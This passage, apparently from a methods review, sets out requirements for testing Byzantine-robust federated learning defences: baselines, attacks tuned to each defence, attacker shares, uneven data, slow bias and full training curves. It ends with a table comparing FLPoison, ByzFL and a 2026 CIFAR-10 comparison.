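A test of a defence needs at least two baselines. A run with plain averaging under attack shows whether the attack was strong enough to need a defence, and a run of the defence without attackers shows how much the defence itself harms the model. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* includes an undefended run under attack, but its only run without attackers uses plain averaging, so it can't separate the attack's harm from the defence's.

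A third baseline would train on the honest clients alone. Attacking clients also withhold useful data, which even a perfect defence could not replace. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* notes that earlier work lacks this baseline.

The test should tune each attack to the defence and use several attacker shares, including small ones. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts by about 340,000 Stack Overflow users, with 50 clients per round. Directed deviation did serious damage when 20 percent of clients were hostile but had no effect on plain averaging below 2 percent. This result applies only to that attack, since a single client with λ above 49 could still reverse the average in a round of 50.

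The data should be uneven, ideally because they come from different people or institutions. Overall accuracy can hide a failure on such data. If 1 percent of bank transactions are fraudulent, a model that labels every transaction legitimate is 99 percent accurate. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy for each class and each client, but only 4 percent of the papers they surveyed evaluated clients separately.

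Slow bias appears only after many rounds, and only if the step size stays large enough for it to add up. FLPoison trains on CIFAR-10 for 800 rounds with one gradient per round, but its published settings cut the step size a hundredfold halfway through and again after 80 percent of the run. The last 400 rounds can therefore move the model only about as far as two or three of the early ones.

Chen and colleagues propose comparing accuracy with and without an attack in each of the last 10 percent of rounds, then reporting the average drop in accuracy and how much it varies. This would reveal a late collapse, but only the whole loss curve can reliably show whether an attack slows training or keeps the error from falling below some level. They have built the accuracy measure into their test software, but their published experiments cover only backdoors.

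The table shows how far the three comparisons meet these requirements.

| Requirement | FLPoison | ByzFL | 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | Yes | Up to the tester | Yes |
| Each defence without an attack | Only an average over defences | Up to the tester | Yes |
| Attacks tuned to each defence | No, though directed deviation targets Krum | Yes, for two attacks | No, the same attacks for every method |
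| Several attacker shares | Yes, on MNIST | Yes | Only for label flipping and random gradients |
| Uneven data | Yes, artificial | Yes, adjustable | Only for Grad-BANT |
| Enough rounds to reveal slow bias | Doubtful | Up to the tester | Doubtful, with 200 rounds |
| Whole training curve | No | Accuracy curves, but the summary score uses the highest accuracy | No, highest accuracy and time to reach 60% |
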